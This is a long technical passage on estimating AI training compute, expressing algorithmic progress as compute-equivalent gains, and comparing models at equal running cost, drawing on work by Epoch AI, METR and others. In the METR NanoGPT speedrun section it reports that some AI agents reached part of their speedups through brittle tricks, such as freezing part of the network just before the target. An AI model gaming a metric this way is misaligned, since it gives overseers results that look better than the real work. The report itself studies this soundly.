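Even FLOP are not entirely uniform. Some developers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. OpenAI, as quoted by AI Impacts, and Epoch AI both count the two separately but ignore numerical precision. Denain and Wu give the H800, a Chinese-market version of the H100, a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion with 8-bit numbers. A laboratory that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can therefore perform up to 53% more FLOP in the same chip-hours.

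Chip-hours are easy to record but hard to compare over time. Brundage's rule that one GPU counts as five CPUs was a reasonable shortcut for comparing papers from about the same time, but it treats all GPUs as equal. The GPUs that trained AlexNet each had a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, while the V100, released in 2017, reaches 125 trillion, partly by using less precise numbers. More recently, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the number of Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom grew by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, while the compute they provided doubled.

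Tokens are a convenient unit for measuring the use of a single model. Comparing token counts between models can be misleading, because a larger model uses more FLOP per token and different models divide text differently. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters of English, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2, so the same text takes about a fifth fewer tokens with Llama 3.

Laboratories pay for compute in dollars, and converting FLOP into dollars takes two steps. At 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, Llama's 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP take about 26 million GPU-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for H800s, the run would cost between $40 million and $79 million. The same FLOP will cost less next year, which changes any trend measured against dollars. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Suppose a laboratory's spending grows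 at that rate for three years, each dollar buys 49% more computation every year, and its score on some test rises by 20 points.

| Unit | Growth over three years | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 64-fold | 3.3 |
| FLOP | about 210-fold | 2.6 |

The dollar figure would overestimate the effect of doubling FLOP. Whatever the unit, the gain per doubling also includes any improvement in methods over the three years.

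A FLOP count can also miss changes in hardware. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips.

### What laboratories disclose

Many companies no longer publish the numbers that these methods need. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI developers out of 100 for openness and found that training compute was among the topics they disclose least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The fall may partly reflect changes in the questions and the companies covered, but some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the most open, reported 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for its model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for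 Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Companies may well have done larger runs since then that outsiders can't confirm.

Epoch AI estimates the missing figures from whatever is available and grades its confidence in each. It expects the true value to lie within these limits 90% of the time:

| Grade | Possible error | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold either way | Developer's own figures, or only utilisation unknown |
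| Likely | 10-fold | Several details unclear |
| Speculative | 31-fold | Hardware and training time mostly guessed |

OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the lowest grade. According to leaked data reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. With a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second per GPU and a utilisation of 30–50%, that comes to between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The range is narrow, but its accuracy depends on the leaked data. Developers can estimate their own compute much more accurately, and PPC Land reports that the EU guidelines require them to do so to within 30%.

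If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI may infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the model's scores. These estimates are useless for compute-normalised evaluation because they assume that the model is about as efficient as the others, which is what a grader wants to find out. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any analysis of how scores relate to compute.

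### What a threefold error does to a grade

Suppose a new model matches last year's best score with an estimated 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, compared with an estimated 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the old model. The new methods seem to need a fifth of the compute. If the old figure is exact but the new one could be off threefold either way, the saving could be anywhere from 1.7-fold to 15-fold. If both figures have independent threefold errors, the errors combine to a factor of about 4.7 (3 to the power √2), and the range widens to between 1.1-fold and 24-fold. With independent tenfold errors in both, it runs from 0.2-fold to 130-fold, so the new methods might even need more compute than the old ones. Errors shared by both estimates matter less. For example, if an analyst assumed the same wrong utilisation for both models, the ratio would not change.

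A threefold error matters less for trends over long periods. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so the error equals roughly eight months of growth.

An error in the compute estimate can change whether a single forecast comes true. Suppose someone gave an 80% chance that a model would score at least 68 on a test with last year's training compute. The best model scores 78 with an estimated ten times as much compute, and scores on this test rise by about 8 points for every tenfold increase. Adjusted for compute, the score is 70, so the forecast comes true and its squared gap is 0.04. If the model actually used thirty times as much compute, the adjusted score is about 66, so the forecast is false and its squared gap is 0.64.

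The grade of Brundage's forecast about A3C's data depended on a revision of this size. Bellemare changed his answer to yes after roughly tripling his estimate of how many frames A3C used.

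## Expressing better algorithms as an equivalent amount of training compute

After estimating how much compute two models used, a grader still needs to measure how much better the newer model's methods are. Researchers usually measure this in compute too. If a new training method matches the old method's result with a fifth of the FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain is five, because the old method needs five times as much compute to do equally well.

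A common unit lets researchers compare improvements as different as a new network design and a cleaner set of training texts. But a method's gain can depend on how much compute researchers use in the comparison, which older method they compare it with and how they measure performance. These choices help explain why published estimates of yearly progress range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

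Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*):

$$P_{\text{new}}\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right) = P_{\text{old}}(C)$$

Suppose the old method reaches performance *P* on some fixed measure using *C* FLOP, and the new method reaches the same performance using *C*/*f*(*C*). If the old method needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, then *f*(10<sup>24</sup>) = 5. Most papers report the value of *f* at a single budget. If the new method's performance levels off, no amount of compute will let it match what the old method achieves with a very large budget, so *f* is undefined at that budget.

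Effective compute builds on this definition. Epoch AI's newsletter explains it with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, where a better method moves the line to the left. If every point moves equally far, a single multiplier describes the gain, and effective compute is the physical training compute times that multiplier. A model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, using methods five times as efficient as those of a reference year, has an effective compute of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Like a price adjusted for inflation, the figure expresses this year's FLOP in the FLOP of another year. If the slope of the line also changes, the multiplier depends on the amount of training compute.

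### Early estimates and the choice of target

For ordinary software, researchers can measure the gain from better algorithms by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test of programs that solve logic problems. Programs from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware, so better programs had helped about as much as better hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50–100% as large as those from hardware in fields such as chess, factoring and linear programming.

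Hernandez and Brown (2020) brought the approach to machine learning. They re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, an average of about 1.7-fold a year.

The rate can be very different for a target other than AlexNet's accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated how quickly the compute needed for several levels of accuracy had fallen. For 60%, close to AlexNet's level, it halved every 7.7 months, which is about threefold a year. For 88%, roughly the level of the best recent models, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 20 days, which would be a gain of about 250,000-fold if it continued for a year. This faster rate probably reflects how little time had passed since a model first reached 88%, because the first model to reach a level often uses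 more compute than necessary and others soon reach it with less.

### Twenty-two thousand-fold

Ho and colleagues avoided choosing a target by fitting one equation to many language models. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of a text. Their data came from 231 models tested on collections of English text, with publication dates from 2012 to 2023. Their preferred equation has this form:

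$$L = A\,(N e^{gt})^{-\alpha} + B\,(D e^{ht})^{-\beta}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *t* the number of years from a reference date to the model's publication. The first term is the error from having too small a model, and the second is the error from having too little data. The growth rates *g* and *h* represent better methods, which make the same parameters and tokens count for more each year, so both terms shrink even if *N* and *D* stay the same.

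Ho and colleagues could work out from the fitted numbers how quickly the parameters and data needed for a given loss were falling. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the rate at which the required compute falls is the sum of the two rates. If the required parameters halve every 24 months and the required data halves every 12, the required compute halves every 8, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

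They estimated that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The ten best-fitting versions of the equation, out of about 90, gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, with a wider interval.

Extending the trend over 2014–2023 gives an algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold, the figure that later papers quote most. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth. Ho and colleagues also estimated what improved performance itself, and credited 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to better methods.

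Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues note that they found no gain even half that large in their data, and that the figure doesn't account for the possibility that some methods help only at large scale. The estimate also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, and it can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

### When laboratories choose their own budgets

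The equation assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that some laboratories are ahead of others, and that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. This makes it hard to tell statistically whether a model is good because of its data and compute or because of its methods.

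The direction of the error depends on how laboratories behave. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and understates progress. But if laboratories with good methods decide they are already ahead and don't need to buy more data, the equation underestimates the effect of data, attributes too much to the passing of time, and overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when good methods tended to go with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to go with less (−0.5).

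Whitfill suspects that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' equation put it at about 0.04. The data term shrinks each year at the rate *h*β, so if β is nine times too small, *h* must be nine times too large to produce the same yearly fall. If the whole estimate were wrong by that factor, the compute needed would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's joint first author, conceded in Epoch AI's newsletter that the argument was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

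A full ninefold correction would be hard to reconcile with some simple comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. One pair of models isn't conclusive, though, and a benchmark score can improve for reasons that barely affect loss.

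### One capability scale for many benchmarks

Newer models are hard to compare with old ones because they soon reach the top of any benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Their model of a score is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\text{slope} \times (\text{capability} - \text{difficulty})\big)$$

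where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models never need to have taken the same test, provided that other models link their tests together. The scale has no natural zero, so Ho, Denain and colleagues gave that value to the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

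They then related capability to training compute:

$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{FLOP}) + b$$

*k* measures the benefit of more compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from families of models that Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes. Since the models in a family share their methods, differences between laboratories can't distort *k* in the way that Whitfill described. *k* averaged 0.168 across three families. They then used this value to calculate *b* for every other model with a known training budget. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year.

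If two models have the same capability but the newer one has a *b* higher by Δ*b*, its compute must be lower by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). For one year, that factor is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods account for about 0.30 of that. To produce the other 0.25, compute would have to grow about 4.4-fold a year (exp(0.25/0.168)), which is close to the fivefold growth in Epoch AI's data. By this estimate, methods contributed a little more than half of the recent growth in capability, whereas the 2024 paper attributed most of the improvement in loss to scaling.

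The 6-fold figure has a range from 1 to 50, mainly because *k* is so uncertain.

| Family used to find *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold |

A low *k* raises the estimate in two ways. It attributes less of the rise in capability to compute and more to better methods, and it means that the old methods would have needed more extra compute to achieve the same rise. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

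Other ways of fitting the same data gave gains from 2.7-fold to 20-fold a year. A simpler method, looking for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, gave gains from 2-fold to 400-fold a year. With few models, one pair can produce an absurd trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that fivefold gain every month would give a gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244 million-fold, a year.

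The equation with *k* and *b* also assumes that better methods raise *b* without changing *k*, so the gain is the same at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP as at 10<sup>25</sup>. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they had too little data to test this assumption.

### What changes if the gain grows with compute

A small difference in how two methods improve with scale has large effects. Researchers often find that a model's reducible loss, the part above a floor that no model can get below, falls as a power of training compute. Suppose that it falls as *C*<sup>−0.10</sup> under an old method and as *C*<sup>−0.12</sup> under a new one, and that the methods are equally good at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. Setting the two losses equal gives

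$$f(C) = \left(\frac{C}{10^{15}}\right)^{1-0.10/0.12} = \left(\frac{C}{10^{15}}\right)^{1/6}$$

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 3.2 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 100 |

Someone who tested both methods at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP would find that the new one needs about 1.5 times as much compute, and might abandon it.

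The gain also depends on which method's compute is the starting point. It is 10-fold when the old method uses 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, but if the new method uses that amount, the old one needs about 16 times as much to match it.

Suppose that nobody invents anything after the new method, but the compute budget used to compare the two methods grows fivefold a year. The measured gain still rises by 31% a year, since 5<sup>1/6</sup> is about 1.31. An observer who assumed that each method gives a constant gain would conclude that researchers were making steady discoveries.

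### Evidence from taking modern models apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. For each change, they compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44-fold, and the AdamW optimiser 1.67-fold over a simpler one. The largest gain from a single component, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps a network's internal numbers in a stable range.

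These gains don't multiply. Going back to a 2017-style transformer by replacing four components together raised the training compute needed only 1.33-fold, although the separate results predicted 3.55-fold. Changing from an LSTM, the main kind of language model before the transformer, to the modern transformer reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, while multiplying the parts predicts 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, and the test would then exaggerate how much engines have improved. Someone who multiplies a laboratory's published improvements together will therefore tend to overestimate the total.

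Even with generous estimates from other papers for the effects of better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs, the gain at this small scale was about 76-fold, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

To look for the rest at larger scales, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The reducible loss fell as *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTMs and *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the modern transformers, so the transformer's compute advantage roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, and the fitted curves give about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. The modern and 2017-style transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at nearly the same rate.

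The benefit of a better division of the compute budget between parameters and data also depends on scale. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues implied that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with their Chinchilla model that both should grow about equally. The two rules give similar results at some budgets, but at large budgets the older rule wastes more and more compute.

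Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352-fold |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 paper's 22,000-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012 and the 2024 paper counts from 2014. The yearly rates are easier to compare. They are about 2.1-fold for Gundlach and colleagues and 2.7-fold for the 2024 paper, which are not far apart given the uncertainty in both.

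A small laboratory with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP saw much less of this progress, perhaps a 20-fold gain over the whole period, or about 1.3-fold a year. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in computing power every two years, gives a 32-fold gain in ten years.

Whether there was any progress can even depend on the choice of baseline. For example, in a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at 2-fold relative to ordinary transformers.

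### How far the small experiments can be trusted

The weak point is the extrapolation to a 2023 budget about 65,000 times larger than that of the largest transformer in the scaling experiments. That model had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. To test how much the extrapolation matters, Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the result at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, compared with the original 22,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

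They also admit that LSTMs might do better with more tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody made the same effort for LSTMs after 2017. If better settings improved the LSTM's exponent, the gap would shrink.

Other work suggests that scale matters more than the reconstruction assumes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts also grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in the other. If they are right, the constant 2-fold advantage is too low, and the zero-growth example above should show some growth even against ordinary transformers. Other techniques become less useful as compute grows. Forethought mentions a paper which found that filtering out poor text helps at small compute budgets and hurts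 at large ones.

Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew as it actually did, and about every 13 months when compute was held at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute came from the transformer.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that the usual formula, in which capability depends on algorithmic quality *A* times training compute *T*, is wrong. They offer an extreme alternative:

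$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here better algorithms help only while *A* is smaller than *T*. Once *A* reaches *T*, further improvements bring no benefit until compute catches up. Under the usual formula, a large enough improvement in algorithms could make up for any shortage of compute.

But they also suggest not reading too much into the past, because laboratories expected their budgets to keep growing and so had a strong incentive to look for methods that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for and find other methods that work at a fixed budget. We can't tell from the historical record how many such methods exist.

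Epoch AI accepts that scale-dependent methods explain part of the measured gain but doubts they explain all of it. Capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. With distillation, for example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, using about 3% of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

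### From 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

The newest estimates differ even more. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses records from a contest in which entrants train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. With data and model size held fixed, methods improved about 1.6-fold a year. The comparison is controlled but covers only small models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, measures how quickly the least compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls as later models are released. The weighted average over several capability levels is about 60-fold a year. Developers who are catching up can copy ideas and sometimes train on a stronger model's outputs, so their compute savings may be a poor guide to how fast the leading laboratories are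 improving.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Data and size of a small model | 1.6-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM baseline, with compute rising each year | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on English text | 2.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6-fold |
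| MIRI | Capability that others have already reached | 60-fold |

Most of these estimates leave out post-training or capture only part of it, but Epoch AI tried to include it in its best guess of tenfold a year.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply a halving every 6 to 8 months. One is the 2024 estimate from loss, another is a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third comes from *The Price of Progress*, which tracked the falling cost of running models. The cost of training models needn't fall at the same rate as the cost of running them, so the similar numbers support each other less than they seem to.

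Using a different estimate of algorithmic progress can reverse an analyst's conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each grow threefold a year, in which case each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating. They estimate the actual figure at no more than about 9%, which is too low. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough.

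### What a claim about better methods has to state

A claim that methods improved by some factor can be checked only if it specifies the baseline method, the compute level and the measure of performance. For example, another researcher could test the claim that a modern transformer trained with about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP reaches a loss on web text that a one-layer LSTM would need 29 times as much compute to reach. The claim that "algorithms improve threefold a year" is too vague to check because it includes none of these details.

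Suppose someone had predicted that a new method would cut the compute needed tenfold, and the method turned out to be the one in the worked example. The forecast is correct for a laboratory whose old method used 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, but it is false at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, where the saving is 3.2-fold, and far too low at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If the forecast didn't specify a compute budget, the grade depends on which one the grader chooses.

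The baseline matters most in claims about the future. A method's advantage over LSTMs can keep growing for years without helping anyone who already uses transformers, so a forecast of next year's progress should use laboratories' current methods as the baseline.

Which improvements count depends on how performance is measured. Loss doesn't reflect most of what post-training adds. Benchmark scores do, but developers may have optimized their models for those particular tests. *A Rosetta Stone* looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks on which leading laboratories publish their results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, which is about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference could have been due to chance.

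## Comparing systems at equal running cost

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much training compute a laboratory saves. The finished model also costs money to run, and its score depends on how much the user spends on each task.

One way to raise a model's score is to let it reason for longer before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its effort settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, the model's output on the company's tests grew from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and its score rose from 58 to 66. Users can also give a model tools, such as a terminal where it can run code and check its work, or let it answer again after a failure. These methods all make a single attempt longer. Users can instead run several copies of the model in parallel on the same task.

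Parallel attempts help only if their results differ. Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks in a test. If it has a 40% chance on every task, ten independent attempts will succeed at least once on 99.4% of them (1 − 0.6<sup>10</sup>). If it solves the same 40% every time, nine more attempts add nothing. Someone also has to pick out the right answer from the attempts, which is easy for code that comes with tests and hard for medical advice.

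### Different measures, different winners

A model's result on a test is therefore a curve of score against budget. Suppose model A scores 40% at $1 per task and gains 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, while model B scores 30% at $1 and gains 20 points. If *x* is the number of dollars spent per task, then

$$\text{A} = 40 + 10\log_{10}x \qquad\qquad \text{B} = 30 + 20\log_{10}x$$

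Systems A and B both score 50% at $10. A scores higher below that budget and B scores higher above it. The lines can't continue forever, since B's would reach 100% at about $3,200.

In July 2026 METR published a catalogue of ways to reduce such curves to a single number. The table gives several of these numbers for A and B. It also gives the average score over a range of budgets, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of that range on a logarithmic scale.

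| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at $1 | 40% | 30% |
| Score at $100 | 60% | 70% |
| Cost of scoring 40% | $1 | $3.20 |
| Cost of scoring 60% | $100 | $32 |
| Points gained per tenfold spending | 10 | 20 |
| Average score, $1 to $100 | 50% | 50% |
| Net value per task, if a solution is worth $100 | $42 | $40 |
| Net value per task, if a solution is worth $1,000 | $520 | $601 |

Most published results give the score at a fixed budget, and some benchmarks, including the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, limit the cost. A single budget is enough if scores have stopped rising by that point. Evaluators sometimes raise the budget until the score levels off and report that score, but it may still be rising at the largest budget they can afford. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety and proposes evaluating models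 by the whole curve of score against budget.

Comparing what systems cost to reach a fixed score is useful to a buyer who needs a certain quality. If a new model reached every score at half the cost of an older one, a single ratio would fully describe the improvement. But new models often reach scores that older ones can't reach at any price, and the ratio is undefined at those scores.

The slope shows how much further spending will raise the score, but ranking by slope puts B ahead even for a user who will never spend more than $1. Points per tenfold increase in spending is a natural unit when the curve is straight on a logarithmic scale. For a measure with no ceiling, such as the speed of a program, a power law may fit better, with each 1% increase in spending raising the score by a constant percentage. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the budget raises the score by 23%.

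A system's average score depends on the range of running costs it covers. Systems A and B have the same average from $1 to $100, but if the range extends to $1,000, B averages 60% and A averages 55%.

To calculate net value, the user must judge what a solution is worth. If a solved task is worth *V* dollars and *s*(*x*) is the chance of solving it with a budget of *x* dollars, the user chooses the budget that maximises *V* × *s*(*x*) − *x*. When *V* is $100, the best budget is $4.34 per task for A and $8.69 for B. A is the better purchase if a solution is worth less than about $157. METR warns that value may not rise evenly with reliability, since going from 95% to 100% can matter far more than going from 40% to 45%.

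### The budget at which people become the better purchase

A person's progress also forms a curve, and METR (2026) proposed comparing agents with people by finding where the two curves cross. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same money:

$$\text{expenditure horizon} = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

Here *s<sub>A</sub>* is the agent's score and *s<sub>H</sub>* is the person's. The measure assumes that agents do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones. METR considers this a good description of most tasks so far.

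METR tried this method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It first estimated what human progress costs. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and multiplied the results by 1.58 because its estimates for those six were too low. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, which at $150 an hour comes to $2,400. METR rounded this to $2,500.

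Six AI models then worked alone to beat the record from March 2026, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and GPU time. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved no improvement, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest and GPT-5.5 at $2,300.

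A horizon of $3,300 means that when Opus 4.8 had spent that much, it had made training about 1.3% faster, the same speedup a person would have achieved for the same money. By the end of its run, its speedup had reached about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work should produce a speedup of about 4%.

These horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
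|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR writes that the ranking is roughly the same in all three cases, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the first. The $14,400 is more than METR allowed for a run, so METR presumably assumes that Opus 4.8 would have made no further progress.

The true human cost may well be above $2,500. METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average. On the other hand, some of the agents' gains were of little use. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Much of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached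 the target.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test newer models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also didn't measure people working with AI, who might do better than either alone. If agents come to beat people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the horizon will have no finite value, but the cost ratio at a fixed score would still work.

METR also defines the saving from using an agent as the largest amount by which a person's cost exceeds the agent's for the same score. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% speedup for $600 and then makes no further progress, while a person's work costs $2,500 for each 1%. The agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500, but the saving is only $1,900.

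### What token limits hide

Most evaluations stop an attempt after a set number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures what models can do with more tokens. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also reused results from two sets of hacking tests with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens, bringing the total to twelve models.

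In the main experiment, each model made ten long attempts at every task. In five of them it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row. When the text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

The table shows the average gain from raising the limit. Where published limits vary, the starting point is the highest one. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the limit.

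| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Points gained | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (work in a terminal) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
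| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench per tenfold increase in the limit is close to that on FrontierMath. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but the limit rose by only 37%, so the small gain does not show that the benchmark is almost exhausted. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and varied greatly between models.

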